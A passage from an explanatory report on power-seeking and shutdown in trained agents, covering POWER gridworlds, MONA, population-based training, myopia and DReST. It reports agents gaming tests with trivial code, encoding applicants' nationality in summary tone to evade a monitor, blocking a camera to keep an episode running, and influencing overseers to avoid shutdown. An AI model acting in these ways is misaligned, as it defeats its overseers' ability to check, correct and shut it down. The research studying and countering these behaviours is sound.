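| Outlying junction | 0.80 | 0.91 to 0.97 |
| Central junction | 0.80 | 0.94 to 0.97 |

In the 3×3 grid, the center has more power than a corner, but the difference falls from 0.083 to less than 0.008 as γ increases. In any connected maze, such differences vanish as γ approaches 1, because the power of neighboring cells can differ by at most 1−γ.

Some differences in power between cells grow at intermediate horizons. The two junctions have almost equal power at γ = 0.01, differ at longer horizons and become equal again as γ approaches 1. But the gap between the highest- and lowest-power cells is smaller at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.01, so "concentrates" describes the pattern and not the size of the differences.

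Absolute POWER increases with the horizon in these grids because the agent can stay in any cell. Harris says it always does, but in the earlier room where the agent had to leave one of two states after each visit, POWER fell as γ rose.

### What a good position is worth

A smaller difference in POWER doesn't mean that a patient agent has less to gain from a good position. POWER is an average per step, and a patient agent counts more steps. A corridor of three cells is simple enough to solve exactly. Every cell is within one move of the middle, so the middle has POWER 3/4 at every γ. From one end, the agent can stay, settle in the middle, or pass through the middle to the far end. Averaging the best of these over uniform rewards gives

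POWER(end) = 2/3 + γ/24 + γ²/24.

The last column below shows the difference in total discounted reward, which is the difference in POWER multiplied by the total weight on future steps, γ/(1−γ).

| γ | POWER at the end | POWER in the middle | Difference | Difference in total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.698 | 0.750 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 0.9 | 0.738 | 0.750 | 0.012 | 0.109 |
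| 0.99 | 0.749 | 0.750 | 0.001 | 0.123 |

The advantage in total reward grows with the horizon but never exceeds 1/8, because a bad starting position delays a patient agent only once, by about one step. In the choice between shutdown and the room with two free states, by contrast, the difference in POWER is 1/6 at every γ. The difference in total reward is 16.5 at γ = 0.99 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The single-agent grids contain no such choice, because the agent can always walk back, so they leave out the irreversible decisions that produce the strongest tendencies in the theorems.

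In reply to a reader's question, Harris suggested adding a "death" state that the agent enters after a fixed number of turns and can't leave. The published series doesn't include that experiment. The grids have nothing to collect, no goals to protect and no abilities to improve. Position is the only form of power in them, so experiments on them can't test whether several convergent behaviors weaken together.

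The heat maps also don't show where an agent goes. A very patient agent that knows its rewards heads for the best of the 31 cells and passes through the center only if the center is on the way. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which an agent would instead head for the state with the highest average optimal value. The agent receives a series of tasks drawn from a known distribution, with as much free time as it needs between them, and it does best to spend that time moving to that state. Harris introduces POWER by describing someone in a similar position, who will have a goal but doesn't yet know what it is.

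Harris expects the POWER of an agent that knows its goal to rise at first, as the agent reaches a useful junction, and then fall as it commits to its destination. A plot of POWER along the agent's path would test this, but the series doesn't include one.

### Adding a second agent

If a few central states are the best positions for many goals, two far-sighted agents might compete for them even if their goals are unrelated. Harris calls the single-agent results only a hint of this. The last part of the series, *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022; simonsdsuo is Suo's forum name), examines the question with two agents in the same maze. Agent H stands for a human and agent A for a powerful AI.

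A state now consists of both agents' positions, and the two agents move at the same time. The calculation has four steps:

1. The program draws a reward function for each agent.
2. It finds H's optimal policy while A moves at random.
3. It fixes H's policy and finds the best policy for A in response.
4. It lets both agents follow these policies and records how much reward each one gets.

The order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people do that their behavior seems fixed while it learns. It also keeps POWER from depending on which equilibrium the agents reach, since two agents that kept adapting to each other could settle into several different ones.

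H's POWER at a joint state s is

POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)],

where V_H is the discounted reward that H collects with its old policy now that A is pursuing its own goal. That policy is usually no longer optimal, so this is a departure from the original definition, which always uses optimal value. A's POWER has the same form, with the value of A's best response to H in place of V_H.

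If the two agents always have the same reward function, they also have the same POWER in every state. When their goals are independent, so that knowing one agent's rewards reveals nothing about the other's, A's position affects H's POWER. At γ = 0.1, H's POWER is 0.680 in one state where A is in a corridor, and 0.653 when H is in the same place but A is at a junction. A's own POWER is higher at junctions and hardly depends on H's position. Across all 961 joint states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is −0.54. Harris and simonsdsuo call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default". In the 3×3 grid, where the POWER correlation was about −0.5, the conflict disappeared on average only once the agents' rewards had a correlation of about 0.2.

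### Where the competition comes from

The way the program assigns rewards explains these results, which seem puzzling because the agents can pass through each other and share a cell. As Harris and simonsdsuo note, the program draws a separate reward for every pair of positions, so when A moves, the rewards of all the cells around H change.

In the version without physical contact, independent goals lead to competition only because each agent's reward depends on where the other agent is. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, neither agent's POWER would depend on the other's position, and the correlation across all pairs of positions would be exactly zero.

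At a short horizon, the effect doesn't require A to pursue a goal. A's choice depends on rewards unrelated to H's, so H would do about as well if A kept moving at random. H has to move without knowing where A will go next, so it picks the cell with the best average reward over A's possible positions. The more positions A can reach, the closer these averages are to 1/2, and the less H gains by choosing among them. If H has four available moves and a one-step horizon, a new calculation gives it an expected reward of about 0.67 when A can reach three cells and 0.65 when A can reach four, close to the reported values of 0.680 and 0.653.

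The dependence on joint positions is somewhat plausible as a model of people and AI systems, since people care what powerful systems around them are doing, but it is a much stronger assumption than unrelated goals. Two agents with goals in different parts of the maze would have no conflict under these rules.

### Longer horizons and physical contact

Harris and simonsdsuo then forbid the agents from occupying the same cell, which lets one block the other. They calculate the correlation with and without this rule, at a short and a long horizon.

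| γ | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the new rule weakens the conflict. Adjacent agents have fewer moves available, so both have less POWER than when they are apart. In the comparison above, the agents are adjacent when A is in the corridor. Under the new rule, H's POWER in that state falls to 0.640, slightly below the 0.651 it has when A is at the junction, which reverses the earlier order.

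For far-sighted agents, the rule makes the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right, and A can trap H there by standing at the exit. A's POWER is highest when H is in one of two cells in that corridor and A is two steps from being able to block the exit. H's POWER is unusually low in the same states. A's rewards depend on H's position as well as its own, so being able to decide whether H leaves is useful for many of A's possible goals. Harris points out in a comment that A must give up its own freedom of movement to block H. A has more POWER while it can still choose whether to block than when it is standing at the exit.

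This option affects the heat maps only when γ is somewhere above 0.9, and Harris and simonsdsuo were surprised by how abruptly it appeared. They report this informally and don't plot it. A threshold makes sense because trapping H takes several steps and brings its benefit only over many later ones. Here a longer horizon does lead to something that looks like power over another agent, but only when the layout has a corridor and the rules allow an agent to block it.

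The four correlations don't support the broader idea that longer horizons make agents more competitive. The correlation is closer to zero at the longer horizon when there is no physical contact, and the same at both horizons when there is, although the reasons for it differ. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences in POWER, and it weights all joint states equally, including those the agents would rarely visit.

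The human agent, H, follows a fixed policy and never responds to A, even when A is about to trap it, so the model describes people who can't adapt at all. An H that could adapt would do at least as well against any given policy of A's. In early tests, Harris and simonsdsuo found that H was generally easier to exploit when it had learned its policy alongside an A with a fixed, predictable policy than alongside one that moved at random.

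They describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples chosen from hundreds of experiments, not as a systematic study. They also suggest trying rarer and more uneven rewards than the uniform ones they used. Gladstone AI, the company Harris co-founded, has released the code as POWERplay, a toolkit that can reproduce every figure in the series. Changing the reward rule so that each agent is rewarded based only on its own cell would be a simple first test of how much the competition depends on the current rule.

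### Power-seeking before a policy is optimal

The single-agent maps describe optimal policies, but an agent in training mostly follows policies that aren't yet optimal. It might favor states with many exits more during training than afterward if those states are easier to find than the ones with the highest reward.

One forum author informally tested this idea about environments in which a few states have very many exits and most have few. The test used policy iteration, which calculates the value of every state under the current policy, switches to the actions that look best, and repeats until nothing changes. The author measured power-seeking as the correlation between a state's value and its number of exits. In a plot of five runs, this correlation was often higher partway through policy iteration than under the optimal policy.

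The experiment is small, and the number of exits measures only local options. In Harris's maze, local options predicted POWER well for the short-sighted agent but not for the far-sighted one. The author also expected the effect to depend on the environment. It could vanish if states with many exits were hard to enter, or if rewards were so common that an agent could find them without passing through such states. Policy iteration also uses a complete model of the environment, so the agents in this experiment don't explore either.

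A similar rise and fall appeared in a language model during actual training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think on the same 76 prompts, which covered topics such as evading shutdown, making copies of itself and hiding unwanted behavior. Another language model judged whether each answer expressed the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. The share that did rose from 25 percent after training on example answers to 38 percent after training on preferences between answers. It peaked at 46 percent early in reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable solutions, then fell to 12 percent by the end.

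The decline is clearer than the height of the peak. Between the first version and the last, 13 answers stopped showing such reasoning and 3 started to. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55 percent of answers at the peak, compared with 88 percent for the final version. Alparslan and colleagues also limited responses to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which could have lowered the later scores if the model had learned to reason longer before answering.

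They suggest that this training narrows the model's behavior toward reasoning that earns reward on checkable problems, without creating an open-ended pressure to seek power. That would fit a setting where control over later tasks brings no reward. But they didn't vary the horizon or the stakes, and they scored the model's written answers rather than its actions. Testing the explanation would require training agents that differ only in their horizons and comparing their choices.

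## Experiments with agents trained on short horizons

Researchers have trained agents that differ only in how far ahead their training looks. The results need careful reading because "myopic" can describe three different things:

- a training rule that ignores later reward, so an action gets credit only for what follows within a short window;
- a goal that ends soon, so the agent itself doesn't care about anything later;
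- a limited search depth, so the agent considers only a few steps ahead when it plans.

An agent can have one of these without the others. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet write coherent paragraphs. A chess program may search only a few moves ahead to win an eighty-move game. The forum essay *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from "myopic cognition", which is short-sightedness in the agent's own reasoning. This distinction is similar to the one between the training discount and the learned horizon.

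The prediction that power-seeking fades applies most directly to an agent whose goal ends soon. Suppose an action reduces reward by c now and increases it by b on the next step. An agent with discount factor γ gains by taking the action only if γ > c/b. If γ = 0, the agent never gives up reward now for a later gain, however large.

### A planner that looks N steps ahead

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gives a formal design for an agent with limited search depth, which acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead. At each step, the agent uses what it has learned about its environment to build an imaginary world that starts from the present situation and ends after N steps. It finds the policy that collects the most reward in that world, then takes that policy's first action in the real one. Holtman calls this counterfactual planning because the agent plans in a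 world that deliberately differs from the real one.

This planner never invests in new capabilities that pay off only after more than N steps. Holtman expects this to make its actions easier for people to interpret. It also means mistakes in the reward function about the distant future have no immediate effect on safety. If people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

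Nothing beyond step N can affect Holtman's planner, whereas a large enough reward at any distance could change a discounting agent's decision. The two still need similar horizons to build the solar panel described earlier, which uses up one unit of reward and yields 0.1 per step. By a new calculation, if production starts after one step, a planner that doesn't discount within its window builds the panel when N is at least 11. If production starts after ten steps, N must be at least 20. The discounting agent needed horizons of 11 and 18 steps.

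The planner can still seek power within its window. If staying switched on brings reward during the next five steps, a planner with N = 5 has a reason to avoid shutdown. It may also gather resources if its reward function assigns them value. Many chess programs similarly search a few moves ahead and then count the pieces to estimate how the rest of the game will go.

### How MONA trains an agent

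MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) combines a myopic training rule with an overseer who supplies the foresight. Farquhar and colleagues developed it at Google DeepMind to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. It is multi-step if it requires at least two steps that work only in combination.

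Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the reward that follows in the episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. MONA credits the action only with

r^I + r^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. An agent can still learn a plan with many steps, but each step has to look useful to the overseer in advance.

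Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of which variables influence which to prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode. They also prove that under MONA, the agent has an incentive to control only the state and reward that its present action directly affects, along with the overseer's approval of that action. It could therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action, but not by preparing to mislead the overseer later.

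They also prove that MONA can reproduce fully far-sighted behavior. If the approval equals the value an optimal agent could get from the next state, the trained agent is optimal for the original long-term problem. In the candy problem, a learner given this approval would wait exactly as often as a far-sighted agent, although its training optimizes only one step ahead. A myopic training rule therefore doesn't guarantee less power-seeking, because the amount that remains depends on which actions the overseer approves.

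### Two tasks for a language model

Two of the three test environments use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, and have just two steps, so the comparison is between a horizon of one step and a horizon of two. In each environment, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether reward from the second step also counted toward the first.

In the programming task, the agent writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code that must pass them. A second copy of the model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. Farquhar and colleagues told the agent to act as a bad programmer, because the model already solved such problems well and would otherwise have had little to learn.

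With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that made the second step easy. After about 500 training steps, it responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then writing code that returned the list unchanged. Because of a small penalty for long code, this earned more reward than sorting the list. Later in training, the agent repeated one test and wrote code that returned a constant. Across ten runs of each method, MONA agents earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

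In the loan task, the agent summarizes an application, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A monitor penalizes any mention of the applicant's nationality. The correct answer is always "accept" for Welsh applicants and "reject" for English ones, but it matches the applicant's finances only 70 percent of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

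MONA agents scored about 0.4, while agents with ordinary training scored higher. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply, while the MONA agents' performance didn't change. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through the tone of their summaries, which the monitor rarely detected. For example, a teacher with the same income and expenses got a more negative summary if the teacher was English.

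A negative summary might lead any reader to reject the loan, so this hack may not have needed coordination between the two steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the trained agent, so the hack needed little coordination. Later, the trained agent read its own summaries much better than the copy did.

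In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices, which its longer horizon made profitable. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding information in their opening bids, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA.

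### A gridworld with an adjustable horizon

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, allows much longer horizons. An agent on a 4×4 grid can push two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in only one box, but the reward function gives 1 for every box. The agent can earn the reward twice by using a box to block the camera's view, then pushing both boxes into the hole.

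Blocking the camera takes extra steps early in the episode but allows the agent to earn more reward later. Each step reduces reward by 0.01, so an agent that maximizes reward over the whole episode gains from the second box if getting it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so the hack increases total reward whenever the agent has time to complete it. Blocking the camera also keeps the episode going, so it is the closest behavior to self-preservation in the MONA experiments.

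Farquhar and colleagues calculated the agent's policy by value iteration for horizons from 1 to 50 steps. The approval came from the value function of a policy that pushes in only one box. With accurate approval, an agent with a one-step horizon behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, there were more starting positions from which the agent blocked the camera.

Adding random errors to the approval made agents with short horizons fail at the task more often, so agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to push in even one box, but it hacked less than an agent with very inaccurate approval.

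In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. When this hack required more boxes, the horizon could be longer without the agent using it, as the earlier results on delay suggest.

The researchers also trained neural networks in this environment with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from the researchers' released data and ran small experiments in which a trained classifier gave the approval. The table includes the best of those runs.

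| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with accurate approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (small pilot) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA worked only by steering the agent away from ever trying the hack. They started with a network that always hacked. MONA training removed the hack and taught the intended behavior in about as many steps as training a new network took. The myopic rule therefore changed which behavior training reinforced, even when the agent already knew how to hack.

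### Why a longer horizon can earn less

Optimizing over the whole episode always gives the highest total reward, but lengthening a short horizon can reduce that total. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with three steps and two paths. An agent with a one-step horizon takes the upper path and earns a total reward of 91, while an agent with a two-step horizon takes the lower path and earns −91.

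The following rewards produce this result:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 with −1 and picks the upper path. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and picks the lower path. Only an agent that looks three steps ahead picks the upper path for the right reason.

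The same pattern can occur with reward hacks. An agent may take the first step of a long hack because that step is rewarded immediately, and the remaining steps may then fit within its horizon. The researchers think this is much less dangerous than deliberately searching for a hack, since a strategy that looks good but isn't is hard to find by accident. But because it can happen, they can't prove that a horizon of M steps rules out every hack longer than M steps.

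### What the MONA results measure

The gridworld comes close to the experiment needed to test the theory, because the environment and rewards stay the same while the horizon changes. But it measures only one behavior, multi-step reward hacking. This overlaps with the convergent behaviors when the agent disables oversight or keeps an episode going, but none of the three environments lets the agent stockpile resources, protect its goal or improve its abilities. The results therefore can't show whether the convergent behaviors would weaken together as the horizon shortens.

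These experiments also cover only a few reward functions, in environments designed to reward hacking, so they don't test the theorems' counts of reward functions. They do support the narrower claim that removing credit for later reward can stop an agent from learning a preparatory step that lowers its immediate reward.

MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, an agent could read the tests and write code that lists the expected answers. Similarly, MONA would not discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown if doing so took one action and brought immediate reward.

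### When approval depends on results

The approval must not depend on what the action actually leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this requirement in the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and using the reward for that decision as approval. The hack came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decisions.

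The paper describes several ways to produce approval. In the safest and most restrictive, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves only actions that would help them do it. Less restrictively, the overseer can judge how useful an action would be if the agent carried on. The overseer could also use a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, but traders might spot the hidden nationality signal and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning the problem. In the least restrictive method, the overseer waits for the real outcome and bases approval on the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

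Heath began to explore this range by training classifiers to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behavior or to hacking. None of the runs showed strong reward hacking, but they lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. The best agent completed the task as intended only 12 percent of the time, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. These pilot runs therefore can't show whether the approval was safe or just too weak to teach the agent anything.

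### Non-myopic behavior from learners with γ = 0

Earlier experiments had shown that setting γ to 0 doesn't always produce short-sighted behavior. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a small test based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent plays against its own previous action:

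| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next step's reward by 1, so an optimal agent cooperates if γ is above 1/2 and defects if it is below. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, and agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method and γ = 0 did so almost every time.

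Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. Each learner still used γ = 0, but large populations often ended up cooperating. Cooperation was more common when the outer loop compared the learners more frequently.

This happens partly because the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than any single update does. A learner that has been cooperating starts each step in a better position, so it scores higher and the loop copies it. But cooperation also appeared when the loop compared learners after every step, likely because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its present reward tends to be higher.

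Two further experiments separated these causes. In the first, the outer loop used a policy-gradient method to maximize reward summed over an interval, and it produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. The second had no outer loop and used Q-learning with γ = 0, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly experienced cooperation in the good position and defection in the bad one. As a result, it attributed to its present action some of the reward that its previous action had caused.

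A supervised learning task gave a similar result. The learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so its best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict on the next step. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this, while those trained with population-based training learned to make the worse guess in order to improve their later score.

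Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that another learner benefits from any investment. Context swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the level seen without an outer loop, although one setting with a small population still showed about 20 percent cooperation. It didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training caused users' interests to change faster and further than ordinary training did.

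Later discussion has focused on what kind of selection training uses. A comment under *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests that policy-gradient training, which reinforces single actions, favors defection in such dilemmas, whereas selection among whole policies could favor cooperation. This fits the results of both groups, since Farquhar and colleagues trained their neural networks with policy gradients and the myopic rule worked. But a developer who trained several MONA agents and kept the one with the best long-run results would add an outer loop. The MONA experiments don't test that, because the researchers chose settings where both methods worked and didn't tune them toward any particular result.

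### Objections to myopic training

Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) disputes the claim that approval is safer than reward. Ngo imagines a supervisor who approves any action they expect to lead to more berries. The agent learns to do whatever leads to more berries, including the same convergent behaviors it would learn from a long-term reward for berries.

Supporters of myopic training reply that the supervisor would disapprove if the agent started taking over the world to get berries. They argue that small mistakes in judging single actions are less likely to encourage a catastrophe than small mistakes in a long-term reward. This is persuasive when the supervisor can recognize the harmful step, but weaker when every step looks reasonable, because a supervisor who values open options and spare resources will approve of an agent that gathers them.

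Ngo also argues that myopic training makes agents less capable. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, the supervisor can wait for the reply before rewarding or penalizing the agent, and the learning algorithm assigns some of the credit to the email. In myopic training, the supervisor has to judge the email right away. Waiting for the reply before approving the email would help, but it would also give the agent an incentive to manipulate what the supervisor later sees. The loan experiment with outcome-based approval showed the same kind of problem.

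Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can limit what an agent learns. They doubt it could have taught the Go program AlphaGo its "Move 37", which looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. They partly address this limitation by proving that the trained agent does at least as well as an expert if approval reflects how well that expert would do from the next state. Overseers could also put far more effort into judging an action than the agent puts into choosing it. The researchers recommended against using MONA on the systems of 2025 and see it as a tool for more capable systems whose reward hacks people can no longer detect.

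*Open Problems with Myopia* raises a different difficulty, which would remain even if training did produce an agent that cares only about the present. In its main example, pressing a button gives the agent 1 now and costs it 10 in the next episode. An agent that discounts between episodes should refrain if γ is above 0.1, and a perfectly myopic agent should press. The essay describes several ways in which a myopic agent might refrain anyway:

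- The agent reasons that its past self thinks exactly as it does. If it presses, its past self probably pressed too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it gets 0.
- The agent doesn't know what time it is. Suppose pressing costs 10 to every agent after step 1,000. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is already past that step, it expects to lose by pressing.
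- The agent has a short-term goal that happens to favor refraining, such as a goal of not pressing the button.

The essay is about deception, in which an agent behaves well now to gain something later. It suggests designing agents that ignore the first two kinds of reasoning, but says a capable agent might change itself to use them. No experiment described here shows a trained agent reasoning this way. The Q-learners did cooperate because their past and present actions were correlated, but this cooperation came from a simple error in assigning credit.

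For MONA, the more immediate concern is how long a horizon the agent learns. Carlsmith argues that training a system to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, even if the episodes are short. His argument applies to MONA because its approval signal rewards actions for their expected long-term usefulness. Farquhar and colleagues also say that their method removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave. To find out how far ahead a MONA agent's own goals extend, researchers would have to offer it a benefit that arrives after the training window and that no overseer has approved.

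## Shutdown tests in gridworlds and language-model agents

MONA limits how far ahead training gives credit, so it discourages all long-term investments, including those unrelated to survival. A more selective approach keeps the horizon long but trains the agent to have no preference about when it is shut down. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman et al., 2024) tests whether agents trained this way can still collect coins effectively in gridworlds where they can press a button that delays shutdown.

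### How DReST works

Thornley and colleagues define preference by behavior. An agent prefers one outcome to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Their target condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), requires an agent to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths.

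Their reward function for training such agents is DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent goes through the same gridworld many times without remembering earlier runs. In run number i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) · c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs that had the same length as this one, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. The discount factor γ reduces reward that comes later within a run, while λ reduces reward for repeating a length across runs.

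Suppose there are two run lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long run ten times in a row. Another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while a short run multiplies it by about 1.69. As calculated for this report, an agent that collects as much as it can earns a total of about 19 over 64 runs if it always chooses the same length, and about 67 if it chooses by a fair coin flip. Strict alternation would work about as well, but the agent can't alternate because it doesn't remember its last choice.

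Two scores measure the result. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ p(l) · log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the probability of a run of length l. With two lengths, Neutrality is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 if the agent always picks the same length. Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, counting as available only what it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. An agent that takes only short runs can therefore still have a Usefulness of 1. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes expected DReST reward over a series of two or more runs has the highest possible score on both measures.

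### Results in gridworlds

In the main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. Agents with an ordinary reward function learned to press it almost every time and then collect the most valuable coin, worth 3. DReST agents pressed it about half the time, collecting the coin worth 3 when they pressed it and a coin worth 2 when they didn't.

Each of these agents learned a policy for a single gridworld, so the result didn't show whether the behavior would carry over to new ones. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 gridworlds, then tested them on 200 others. The test layouts did not appear in training, even in rotated or reflected form. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice questions about similar gridworlds.

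| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gridworld | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| PPO, new gridworlds | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C, new gridworlds | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Language model, new questions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The neural networks' Neutrality of about 0.75 corresponds to a 79–21 split, so they still favored one length. Their higher Usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues because agents with ordinary reward had done better in the training gridworlds. The researchers suggest that choosing at random reduces overfitting, in which an agent learns details of the training gridworlds that don't help elsewhere.

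DReST divides by m so that long runs don't get a higher reward just because they contain more coins. In realistic tasks, the right divisor may be unknown, so Thornley and colleagues left it out of one experiment and varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100 while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough, although a Neutrality of 0.5 allows an 89–11 split between short and long runs.

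### Why this differs from lowering γ

Thornley and colleagues used γ = 0.95 for both kinds of agent in the main example, which gives a horizon of 20 steps, much longer than the longest run. In the experiment without the divisor, they set γ to 1. A short horizon therefore can't explain why the DReST agents stopped favoring longer runs.

A new example shows how the two methods would differ. In one maze, an agent can take a coin worth 2, or press the delay button on its way to a coin worth 4 that is one step farther. Without DReST, it presses the button if 4γ > 2, or γ > 0.5. In a second maze, the length of the run is fixed, and fetching a tool takes two extra steps but raises a coin's value from 2 to 3. Fetching the tool is worthwhile if 3γ² > 2, or γ is above about 0.82.

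| Agent | Presses the delay button | Fetches the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, γ = 0.9 | Always | Always |
| Ordinary reward, γ = 0.6 | Always | Never |
| Ordinary reward, γ = 0.3 | Never | Never |
| Optimal DReST agent, γ = 0.9 | Half the time | Always |

Lowering the discount factor γ weakens both behaviors and eventually makes the agent prefer the shorter run. DReST removes the agent's preference about run length but doesn't change its investment in the tool.

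The experiments show that training can separate self-preservation from the pursuit of a goal, but not that ordinary agents have a separate drive to survive. DReST changes the reward so that extending every run no longer maximizes it, and an agent whose only drive was to maximize reward would respond in the same way. The coins are also the agent's goal rather than a resource for reaching it, so the experiments measure only one convergent behavior, self-preservation.

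### From random choices to accepting shutdown

An agent that flipped a coin to decide whether to obey a shutdown request would not be safe. Thornley and colleagues expect capable agents with this training to accept shutdown instead, because real choices usually affect the probability of each trajectory length rather than determine it. An agent that leaves the length to chance has no reason to use resources to change the odds, just as someone who decides by flipping a coin has no reason to pay to bias it.

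For example, suppose an agent that complies will collect 2 in a short run or 4 in a long one. Resisting lowers the total by 1 in either case but raises the chance of a long run from 10 to 90 percent. The expected total is 2.2 for complying and 2.8 for resisting, so an ordinary agent resists. A neutral agent compares runs of the same length, 2 with 1 and 4 with 3, so it complies. If resisting did not lower the total for a given run length, a neutral agent would have no reason to prefer complying.

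Cullen and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts in which the language model could influence a human overseer. Doing so raised the expected reward overall but lowered it at each trajectory length. The model with ordinary training chose to influence the overseer 91 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the DReST model. A fully neutral agent would never do so, and 47 percent is close to the rate for a model that had merely learned to pick at random.

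Later tests on two larger models make that explanation less likely. After DReST training, the average probability of giving something up to influence shutdown was well below one half in both. But one model also became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so was better at every length, so it had learned something broader than neutrality.

### Whether neutrality costs too much

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them. A neutral agent takes the short run half the time, however many coins the long one offers. Thorstad compares its reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you'll be better off if you keep the money. The argument leaves out that not paying makes jail more likely. The neutral agent similarly ignores its influence on how long it runs.

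In the main gridworld, a perfectly neutral and useful agent collects an average of 2.5 per run, 17 percent less than the 3 it could get by always pressing the button. The usefulness metric doesn't include this loss. As the long run becomes more valuable, the share lost rises toward a limit of 50 percent. With ten equally likely run lengths, it could approach 90 percent.

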